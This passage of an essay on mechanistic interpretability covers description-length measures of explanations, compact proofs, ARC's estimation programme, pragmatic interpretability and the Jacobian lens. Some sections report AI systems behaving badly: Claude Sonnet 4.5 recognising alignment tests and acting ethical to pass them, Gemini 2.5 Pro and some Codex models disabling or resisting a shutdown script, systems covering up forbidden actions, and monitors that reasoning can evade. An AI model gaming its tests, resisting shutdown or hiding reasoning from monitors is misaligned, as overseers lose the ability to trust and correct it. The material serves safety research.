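Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the main defenders of causal abstraction, said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. He said this in October, before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, so his complaint about evidence is now somewhat weaker. His other complaint is better supported, because in the equality network that he and his collaborators studied, the account fitted perfectly only after a rotation that mixed neurons. If large language models also spread some of their variables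 across neurons, a researcher could label every neuron sensibly and still miss the variable that the computation uses.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

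In their experiments, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers had the advantage of those examples, so the gap doesn't measure how much was lost by relying on neurons.

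## Judging an explanation by its length and its error

Researchers who study networks neuron by neuron and those who use dictionaries both count the parts they need per token, but their counts are hard to compare. Identifying one entry in the 16-million-entry dictionary for GPT-4 takes about 24 bits (24 yes-or-no choices), while identifying one of the 4,096 neurons that run in a layer of Goodfire's model takes 12. Some researchers therefore measure explanations in bits. They consider an explanation good if it is short and leaves little error, whether or not a person finds it enlightening.

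### A rule and its exceptions

The principle of minimum description length is that the best explanation of some data $D$ is the one with the smallest total

$$L(D) = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

Here $L(M)$ is the length of a rule $M$ in bits, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of whatever else a reader needs to recover the data $D$ exactly, such as a list of exceptions.

The capped adder from earlier has 64 possible inputs. Its output is a whole number from 0 to 8, which takes 4 bits, so a full table takes 256 bits. The rule "add the three numbers" is much shorter but gives the wrong output in the four cases where $x$ and $y$ are both 3. Each exception takes 6 bits to name the case and 4 to correct it. Suppose stating the rule takes 10 bits in some agreed language, and adding "cap the first sum at 5" takes 6 more.

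| Description | Rule | Exceptions for the 64 outputs | Exceptions for 1,024 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 0 | 256 | 4,096 |
| Add $x$ and $y$, then $z$ | 10 | 40 | 896 |
| Add $y$ and $z$, then $x$ | 10 | 40 | 11,844 |
| Add $x$ and $y$, cap at 5, then add $z$ | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The capped rule has the lowest total, 16 bits against 50 for plain addition with its exceptions. The two orders of addition again tie on outputs but differ in the swap experiments. There, each exception takes 14 bits, and the list of exceptions for the wrong order is nearly three times as long as the full table. Description length can therefore favor the more faithful explanation, but only if the data include interventions.

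A reader who can live with some error doesn't need the exceptions. Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, studies the least error that is possible with a given number of bits. For a single network $f$ and a budget of $B$ bits, that is

$$\varepsilon_f(B) = \min_{\text{length}(g)\,\le\, B}\ \text{error}(f, g)$$

where $g$ is a candidate explanation. For the capped adder, the curve starts high. With 4 bits, the best anyone can do is name the most common output, 5, which is wrong for 51 of the 64 inputs. At 10 bits, plain addition brings the errors down to 4, and at 16 bits the cap removes them. From there the curve is flat, and the 256-bit table lies far out on the flat part. Without the cap, the curve would come down slowly from 10 bits to 50, losing one error for every 10 bits.

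Minimum description length selects one point on such a curve by measuring errors in bits. Rate-distortion theory leaves the choice to the user, who might reasonably choose a 10-bit explanation.

### Dictionaries measured in bits

A sparse autoencoder fits this scheme if one imagines sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits which dictionary entries are active and how strongly, and the friend rebuilds the activations from the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, put the cost per token at no more than about

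$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active entries, $B$ is the number of bits for each score, and $D$ is now the number of entries in the dictionary. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 entries, with 65 active per token. At 7 bits per score, a token costs $65 \times (7 + 14.6)$, or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376.

The other extreme is a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one entry is active at a time. The paper reports 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but its formula gives about 2,006. The formula adds the 7 bits for the score, while the reported figure comes from multiplying by 7. With either figure, the autoencoder needs the fewest bits of the three.

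Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance and the alternatives are exact. The comparison also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, the 25,000 entries take about 134 million bits, which the shorter messages would offset after roughly 34,000 tokens. The giant dictionary would have about $10^{602}$ entries, so shorter messages could never offset the bits needed to send it.

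For a fairer test, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared only those with the same reconstruction error. Autoencoders with small dictionaries needed many active entries to rebuild an image, and these entries looked like dots or fragments. Those with very large dictionaries needed few, but the entries looked like whole digits copied from the training data. The shortest total description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

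The same accounting helps with features that split into needlessly narrow variants, like the family behind the label "say 'during'". Suppose features $A$ and $B$ are each active on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can list just those two, or it can have separate entries for "only $A$", "only $B$" and "both". The second option always has fewer active entries on average, so a sparsity penalty favours it. In bits, the answer depends on how often the features occur together:

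| Tokens with both features | Two entries | Three entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no more than chance) | 0.94 bits per token | 0.95 bits per token |
| 9% | 0.94 bits per token | 0.60 bits per token |

A separate entry for "both" is worth having only when the combination is common enough.

An explanation can be short and still unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity: a person must be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. With 25,000 features there are over 300 million pairs, so an explanation that depended on arbitrary interactions between features would be too hard to read, however few bits it took.

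### How short an explanation can get

Rudin's argument was that a readable surrogate must be wrong somewhere unless it could replace the black box. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of this using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$. Rao's complexity gap theorem is that

$$K(g) < K(f) - c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for some input } x$$

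where $c$ is a constant that depends on the programming language. If $g$ matched $f$ everywhere, the program for $g$ would also compute $f$, and it would be shorter than the shortest program that does so.

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that an explanation much smaller than a network's weights must be wrong. $K(f)$ depends on the function the network computes, not on the number of its weights, so it is the same for the earlier three-neuron network as for its one-neuron formula. We also can't look up the limit for a real model, because no general method can compute $K$.

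Rao also shows how long an explanation might need to be for a given error. Suppose $f$ takes $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Then the shortest explanation with a worst-case error of at most $\delta$ has length

$$\kappa_f(\delta) = O\!\left(\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^{d} \log\frac{L}{\delta}\right)$$

The proof divides the space of inputs into a grid and records one output per cell. With $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this takes 64 cells for two inputs and about a trillion for ten. But this is only an upper limit. The average of ten numbers meets the same conditions, and a one-line formula gives it exactly. A function with many inputs needs a long explanation only if it has no simpler pattern. The average also contradicts a lower bound that Rao states for all such functions.

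*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, by Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), has a more surprising result about how length grows as the permitted error shrinks. The explanations are decision trees, which reach a yes-or-no answer by asking a series of simple questions, and the measure of length is the largest number of questions on any path. A good explanation has to work for any mix of inputs, including mixes concentrated on the hardest cases. Bressan and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with a disk, where the task is to say whether a point lies inside:

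- If the questions can use only vertical lines ("is the point to the left of this line?"), no tree can get the disk right to any desired accuracy.
- If the questions can use any straight line, some tree will reach any desired accuracy. But as the points crowd closer to the edge, the tree needs more and more questions, and no limit covers every case.
- If there is a narrow ring around the disk where the answer doesn't matter, a polygon fits inside the ring's outer edge and encloses the disk. A fixed number of questions then gives perfect accuracy for every mix of points.

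An octagon is enough for a ring a tenth as wide as the disk's radius, and a polygon with 23 sides is enough for a ring a hundredth as wide.

The theorem is that, if the questions come from a suitably simple family, either a fixed number of questions is enough for any accuracy, or no limit based on accuracy alone exists. There are no intermediate cases in which the tree grows slowly as the permitted error falls. The same holds for other measures of length, such as the size of a logical circuit.

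The practical value for real networks is limited. A digital network with a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so if the questions can distinguish them all, a large enough tree can contain the answer for every input. The network then falls under the fixed-number case, but the number could be extremely large. Bressan and colleagues also leave open how to find a good tree. The disk example suggests that specifying in advance which inputs don't matter can shorten an explanation. In that example, it turns an explanation with no limit on its length into one with eight questions.

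### Proofs as a test of understanding

Someone has to find exceptions before they can be listed. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove a minimum accuracy for a model, taking into account even inputs that nobody has tried. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed minimum, or both.

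They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single attention head and no MLP layers. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and it copies what it attends to. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each proof by the arithmetic needed to check it. These are four of them:

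| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the model. The second uses the way the model's parts combine: if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, it must be right on the full one. That makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than 5 percentage points. The next step shortens the proof only 16 times further and lowers the guarantee by 25 points, because it assumes the worst case for every detail the explanation leaves out. Assuming the worst case is a stricter test than the usual one of fixing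 the unexplained parts at their averages, as OpenAI did with its sparse circuits.

The guarantee also depended on how faithful the explanation was. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, which is nearly but not exactly true. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose weights fit that assumption more closely. In the group with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models. Researchers can therefore use a guarantee to measure how well an explanation matches the network's internals, without judging by eye.

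Small unexplained errors were a serious obstacle. If 100 leftover errors of size 0.01 all push the same way, they add up to 1, but if their directions are random, they usually add up to about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the first case unless it can be ruled out. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices behind the attention scores separately, the error bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't add up. If so, guarantees will be much harder to prove for deep networks than for these single-layer models, and a guarantee may be useless because the noise is hard to bound rather than because the explanation is poor.

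### Explanations without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, hopes to avoid this obstacle by giving up strict proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) still aims to verify that a network won't behave dangerously, but with a mathematical "explanation" rather than one in ordinary language. A heuristic explanation treats quantities as independent unless it includes a reason not to. For the 100 leftover errors, the estimated total would be about 0.1, and it would be revised if someone pointed out a pattern.

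Surprise accounting scores a heuristic explanation by the number of bits needed to state it plus the surprise that remains once someone accepts it. If a circuit outputs "true" for all 256 of its inputs, someone who expected coin flips starts with 256 bits of surprise. Applying minimum description length to the outputs would select the rule "always true", which is short and exact but doesn't explain why this circuit behaves that way. A heuristic explanation has to account for the outputs using the circuit's gates. However, the number of bits needed to mention a gate depends on which circuits count as typical, and ARC had not found a principled way to decide that.

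ARC's work since 2025 uses a more concrete standard. *Competing with sampling* proposes that understanding a network should let an algorithm estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The overall chance is $10^{-18}$, so finding it by trial would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the chance of each condition separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

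The conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that every network $M$ has an explanation that allows an estimate $G$ of its average output with

$$(G - \mathbb{E}[M])^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

in about the time it takes to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs. That is the accuracy random sampling would give. The estimate must come from the network's structure, not from assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. And because an explanation could cheat by stating the answer, it has to work for randomly chosen questions about the network.

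This standard still requires small error but largely stops requiring brevity. ARC allows the explanation to be about as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will read it.

The clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026). Their method starts from the known input distribution and computes each layer's averages, correlations and, if needed, more complicated statistics from those of the layer before. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which matters when estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

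These networks had random weights, however, so they had learned nothing that needed explaining. In a 2026 overview of the programme, an ARC researcher writes that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case with learned structure, and has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning it wants. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, the largest network its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, without success.

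The ARC overview also gives an example that counts against judging an explanation by program length alone. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without human games, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce its weights exactly. This program is a very good description of AlphaZero by Kolmogorov's measure, but nobody could use it to find out how AlphaZero chooses a move without repeating the entire training run. The overview suggests supplementing it with a series of longer programs that run faster, which means counting computing time as well as length.

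### The part of the length that depends on the reader

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to keep the mathematics while admitting that readers differ. They require an explanation to be compositional, meaning that a reader can work out what the whole network does from descriptions of its parts and how they connect. Their test of fidelity is stricter than matching outputs, because it must be possible to reconstruct what each part computes from its description, to within a chosen error. They judge the shortest explanation that passes to be the best.

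They split the length into two terms:

$$L = L^{\text{rep}} + L^{\text{int}}$$

The representation cost, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the number of bits needed to write down the parts and their connections. Gauderis and colleagues call it objective because it depends only on how the network is divided up, and a computer can try to reduce it. The interpretation cost, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the number of bits needed to connect those parts with concepts the reader already has, and they call it subjective. Rewriting a network in simpler pieces improves the explanation only if it lowers the representation cost by at least as much as it raises the interpretation cost. If a rewrite removes 100 bits of structure, the explanation gets worse for a reader who needs 150 more bits to understand the new pieces and better for one who needs only 50.

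Most methods, including sparse autoencoders, reduce only the length of the representation. That works if the patterns a network uses are mostly ones that people can understand, a conjecture that Gauderis and colleagues call explanatory optimism. They recommend building this conjecture into the measure, with a code that gives shorter lengths to structures they expect people to find readable, such as sparse ones. If the code ranks networks in the same order as readers would, shortening the representation is guaranteed to shorten the whole explanation. But then the supposedly objective term also depends on assumptions about the reader.

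The score is objective in a limited sense. Once researchers have fixed the code, the measure of error and the set of inputs, anyone with the weights can check the score without relying on a feeling of insight. However, the score still depends on which code they chose. Rao relies on a standard theorem that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. That amount hardly matters for a description millions of bits long. For the capped adder, though, the translator could easily be longer than the 34 bits that separate the capped rule from plain addition with its four exceptions, so the choice of language could decide which account scores better.

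## The view that an explanation need only be good enough for its use

Measuring an explanation's length and error does not determine what the explanation is for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. Instead, the team would pick concrete problems in AI safety, try the simplest methods first and judge an explanation by whether it helped.

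A pragmatist can agree with Rudin that any readable account of a large network is wrong somewhere and still use one, because its errors matter only if they affect the task at hand. This is close to Strevens's rule that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome, except that here the user chooses which outcome matters.

### A model that recognised its tests

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose usual alignment tests check whether a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving people. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 took these tests, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

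Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, a direction that they add to or subtract from a model's activations. They ran the model on two prompts, one suggesting that it was in a test and one suggesting that it was talking to a real user, and took the difference:

$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $a_{\text{test}}$ and $a_{\text{real}}$ are the activations on the two prompts, $h$ is the model's activations during an alignment test, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved about 8% of the time with the vector subtracted.

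The subtraction, which used a single pair of prompts, exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, even though nobody had worked out how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. Feature dictionaries did no better, despite the years of work the field had put into them.

The figure of 8% is harder to interpret. The vector might contain something besides test recognition, so subtracting it could itself have caused some of the misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this possible but unlikely. The subtraction also only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. The experiment is good evidence that Anthropic couldn't trust the 0%, but much weaker evidence for any particular rate.

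### What the sparse autoencoders were good for

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active entries, but it couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what researchers could do with an error that was smaller but still substantial. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

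The team learned more once it gave the dictionaries jobs to do. One was to spot harmful intent in a prompt. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which computes

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the model's activations, training sets $w$ and $b$ using labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. A sparse-autoencoder probe does the same with a few dictionary scores in place of $x$. The team had predicted that the second kind would cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because it relied on readable concepts. By and large this turned out to be false, and in 2025 the team reported that plain probes were better at detecting harmful intent.

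The earlier two-neuron dictionary suggests one reason this can happen. Its shorter reconstruction, $5C$, left out $0.2A$. If that 0.2 separates a harmful request from a harmless one, a probe that reads only the score for $C$ lacks information that a plain probe can use.

Some results were positive. The team cites a study in which dictionary features made better detectors of personal information, though worse ones on English-only data. The features were also good for suggesting ideas that nobody had thought to test, such as that a model has a hidden goal or keeps track of which people it knows facts about. Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders help when researchers don't know what they are looking for, and that simpler tools work better otherwise.

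A score for reconstruction error would not have revealed this. Google DeepMind therefore wants the field to judge even ambitious reverse engineering by what it achieves on tasks, a proposal the company admits is more controversial than the rest.

### Trying the easy method first

Most of the problems the team worries about involve future models, which it can't study yet. It therefore looks for a "proxy task" on a current model where success would be real evidence of progress. For open-ended exploration, it aims to find such a task within about two weeks or move on.

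The team's study of shutdown shows that an explanation may need only simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a computer terminal when it received a message that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to let the shutdown happen. This looked like self-preservation.

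The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time. This tests the explanation by intervening on the prompt, without examining any activations. The explanation also has a narrow range, since Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

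*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that partial accounts work because networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour. On this view, networks also have a long tail of messy rules that improve performance, but the successes so far have come from the legible part. The team is content to ignore the messy part, or to put a limit on how much it can matter, and accepts that its understanding will therefore be incomplete.

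### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Anthropic's team reported a similar move in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into readable components. Over the previous year, it had turned towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun describing what he calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

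One reason is that the easiest method, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, may stop working. Developers now catch many problems this way, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini. Lindsey expects this to get harder as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read activations directly might catch problems that the written reasoning doesn't show.

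He also points to past incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what a model was representing when it acted and what in its context led it to act, and they can't wait for a complete account of the network before they do.

The two teams work somewhat differently. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and that his group mostly investigates odd behaviour out of curiosity until it finds out what is going on.

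### The Jacobian lens

One of Anthropic's coarser descriptions is the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's activations at one point into a short list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, defines the lens using the running total that each layer reads and adds to, written $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to $h_{\ell,t}$ will change the final total $h_{\text{final},t'}$ at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian is the table of these changes per unit of the original change.

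This table differs from one prompt to the next. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts of the kind found in training data, and over all pairs of earlier and later tokens:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{all prompts, all } t\le t'}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then use the model's own output weights $W_U$ to turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

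$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

(The functions norm and softmax only rescale the numbers.) A single matrix thus replaces all the layers between $\ell$ and the output. As a prediction of what the model will say next, this is crude, but the averaging has a purpose, which the Dallas prompt can illustrate. Suppose an activation for Texas has these effects on the scores for two words:

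| Word | Effect in the Dallas prompt | Average effect over many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "Austin" | 3.0 | 0.1 |

A Jacobian from the Dallas prompt alone would give "Austin", because the model uses Texas to get to Austin in that sentence. The averaged Jacobian gives "Texas", the intermediate step, so a reader learns that the model represents Texas but not that this leads to Austin.

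Averaging also hides effects that vary between contexts. If an activation raises the score for "leak" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero. If it raises the score by 4 in one context in 1,000 and does nothing elsewhere, the average is 0.004, too small for the word to appear on the list.

What remains can be surprisingly informative. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked to "count to five and introspect deeply", it only counts to five. In the middle layers, however, the lens gives "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as words such as "halfway" and "done", which are in neither the prompt nor the output. In alignment tests, the lens sometimes gives "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. In a model that others had trained to write malicious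 code, the lens gave "secretly" and "trick".

The representations behind these readouts affect what a model does. When researchers suppress the ones that the lens picks out, the model can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning that it doesn't write out. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words like "honest" appeared in its readouts. Removing the matching representations undid most of the improvement.

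The lens is a very incomplete description of the whole network. It covers only single-token concepts, although the researchers have extensions for longer phrases, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A comment on the LessWrong thread *A global workspace in language models* quotes the paper's estimate that the lens captures a median of only 6 to 7% of a concept's vector. The rest might be irrelevant to reasoning, or it might include information the model can use but not put into words.

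A later version improves the lens by leaving out more. In the October 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain that very noisy Jacobians from some token positions corrupt the average. If nine positions give an effect of 1 and a tenth gives −20, the average is −1.1, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten positions. Their J++ lens groups similar activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. In their tests, the new lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

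The J++ lens still uses one matrix per layer, so it applies a matrix fitted to the retained clusters to activations from the discarded clusters too. Its output for those activations could be distorted as well as incomplete.

### Danger in the part left out

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the main reason for wanting more than a good-enough explanation. He argues that people who don't understand a model's internal mechanisms can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. A partial account gives some understanding, but it is likely to leave out a rare and dangerous mechanism.

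Such a gap may barely show in average scores. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that a dictionary might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and the model's loss might still rise by only a small fraction of a unit. The Jacobian lens has a similar problem because it uses only 1,000 prompts. A mechanism that operates in one prompt in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of appearing in none of them. The lens's results hardly changed when the researchers varied the number of prompts, but we would expect that if ordinary prompts are much alike.

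Friedman and colleagues showed in 2023 that a simplified model can closely match the original on familiar kinds of input but diverge from it on new ones. They trained small transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, simplified the models' internal representations, and compared the simplified versions with the originals. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version failed, so a researcher who trusted the simplified version would have underestimated the model.

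The choice of test prompts can therefore decide how interpretable a network looks. In November 2026, testingthewaters argued that this choice was of paramount importance in Goodfire's work on neurons, and listed texts on which an explanation should have to prove itself. They include:

- random patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish, and the odd tokens that are known to make models malfunction
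- system prompts and the documents that set out a model's intended character
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The post also proposes that an explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Much interpretability research might fail this test. For example, if a prompt asks for malware, a reader can guess what the model is processing without finding a feature labelled "malware".

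Shone and Dunlap mention a 2021 finding that the explanations researchers find for a neuron change with the dataset they use. So labels as well as scores can depend on the test prompts, and two groups could describe the same neuron differently without either making a mistake.

### The pragmatists' reply, and the case for full understanding

Google DeepMind's team accepts much of this. It warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions like "I should lie now", but miss real strategic deception. It recommends continually looking for ways a task might differ from the real goal, and testing methods on other kinds of data.

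Some tasks test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. This was still easier than the real problem because the investigators had a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever search for them.

The team also sees interpretability as one safeguard among several. Combining safeguards helps to the extent that they fail in different cases. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. A monitor that reads activations might well fail in different cases from one that reads text, and the team counts this as one of interpretability's main strengths. Developers would have to measure whether the failures really are independent.

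Pragmatists also doubt that full understanding is a realistic alternative. Neel Nanda, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, said that the idea "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messiness to give the robust guarantees some people want. His team lists several obstacles besides the dictionaries' persistent error. Models now act over many steps, using tools and sampling their own outputs, which makes the process to explain far more complicated. When researchers delete one part of a network, other parts may also compensate and hide what the deleted part did.

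Cammarata thinks the field lost hope for the wrong reason. He wants researchers to study the network's own circuits, with AI agents running experiments on a very large scale. His evidence that neurons are readable, published ten months after Google DeepMind's essay, weakens one of the essay's reasons for giving up, the error in dictionaries. It does much less to address self-repair or long chains of actions.

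Others object to judging research by its immediate results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods carry extra overhead yet must compete with simpler methods that don't. The work that survives is the work that scored well, which may not have given the most understanding. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

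The history of science doesn't settle the matter, because both sides can cite it. Much depends on how much time there is. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) will arrive in two to five. Someone who expects more time has more reason to fund research without a clear use. The team agrees that some researchers should do this and doesn't rule out that full reverse engineering could eventually work. It says its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do.

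### Claims that a partial account can support

A partial account can be good evidence about a particular event. If the lens gives "fake" during a test, and removing that representation changes what the model does, then the model probably recognised the test. The absence of "fake" is much weaker evidence that the model took the test for real, because the model may have recognised the test but represented it in a way the lens doesn't capture.

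It can also support a claim about how often something happens, as long as the claim is limited to the kinds of input researchers tested. If a monitor misses nothing in 3,000 randomly chosen test cases, researchers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases of that kind, even if they don't know how it works. But an attacker looks for cases the monitor misses instead of choosing at random, so the figure is a poor guide to how the monitor would perform under attack.

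A claim like "this model has no hidden goal" or "no prompt will make this model help with a weapon" is about the whole network, including the parts an explanation leaves out. An explanation's success on tasks can't establish such a claim, however realistic the tasks are. A partial explanation could establish it only with a proof that the omitted parts can't change the answer. Gross and colleagues did something like this for the accuracy of their tiny transformers, but small unexplained errors made some of the guarantees nearly useless. Google DeepMind hopes to put a limit on the messy part of a large model, and that attempt would face the same difficulty.

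## Whether a high fidelity score picks out one true explanation

A fidelity score can't pick out one true explanation if two contradictory explanations both get a perfect score. That would be a problem for people who score explanations for fidelity, whether in outputs, internal states or interventions, because they generally hope that a higher score means a truer explanation. Fidelity could still rule out bad explanations, but researchers would need another criterion to choose among the rest.

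### Counting the perfect explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ties in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and to accept either case.

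The researchers first worked from the network towards an algorithm. They tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave the right output on every test. Then they looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

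They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

In a larger set of networks trained on various logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one labelled circuit.

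These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and two explanations count as competing even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. But the problem doesn't seem to be limited to logic gates. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

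### Two perfect accounts of one adder

An even simpler network shows how a tie can arise. Suppose a hidden layer copies three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the output adds all three in a single step. One researcher proposes that the network adds $x$ and $y$ first, while another proposes that it starts with $y$ and $z$.

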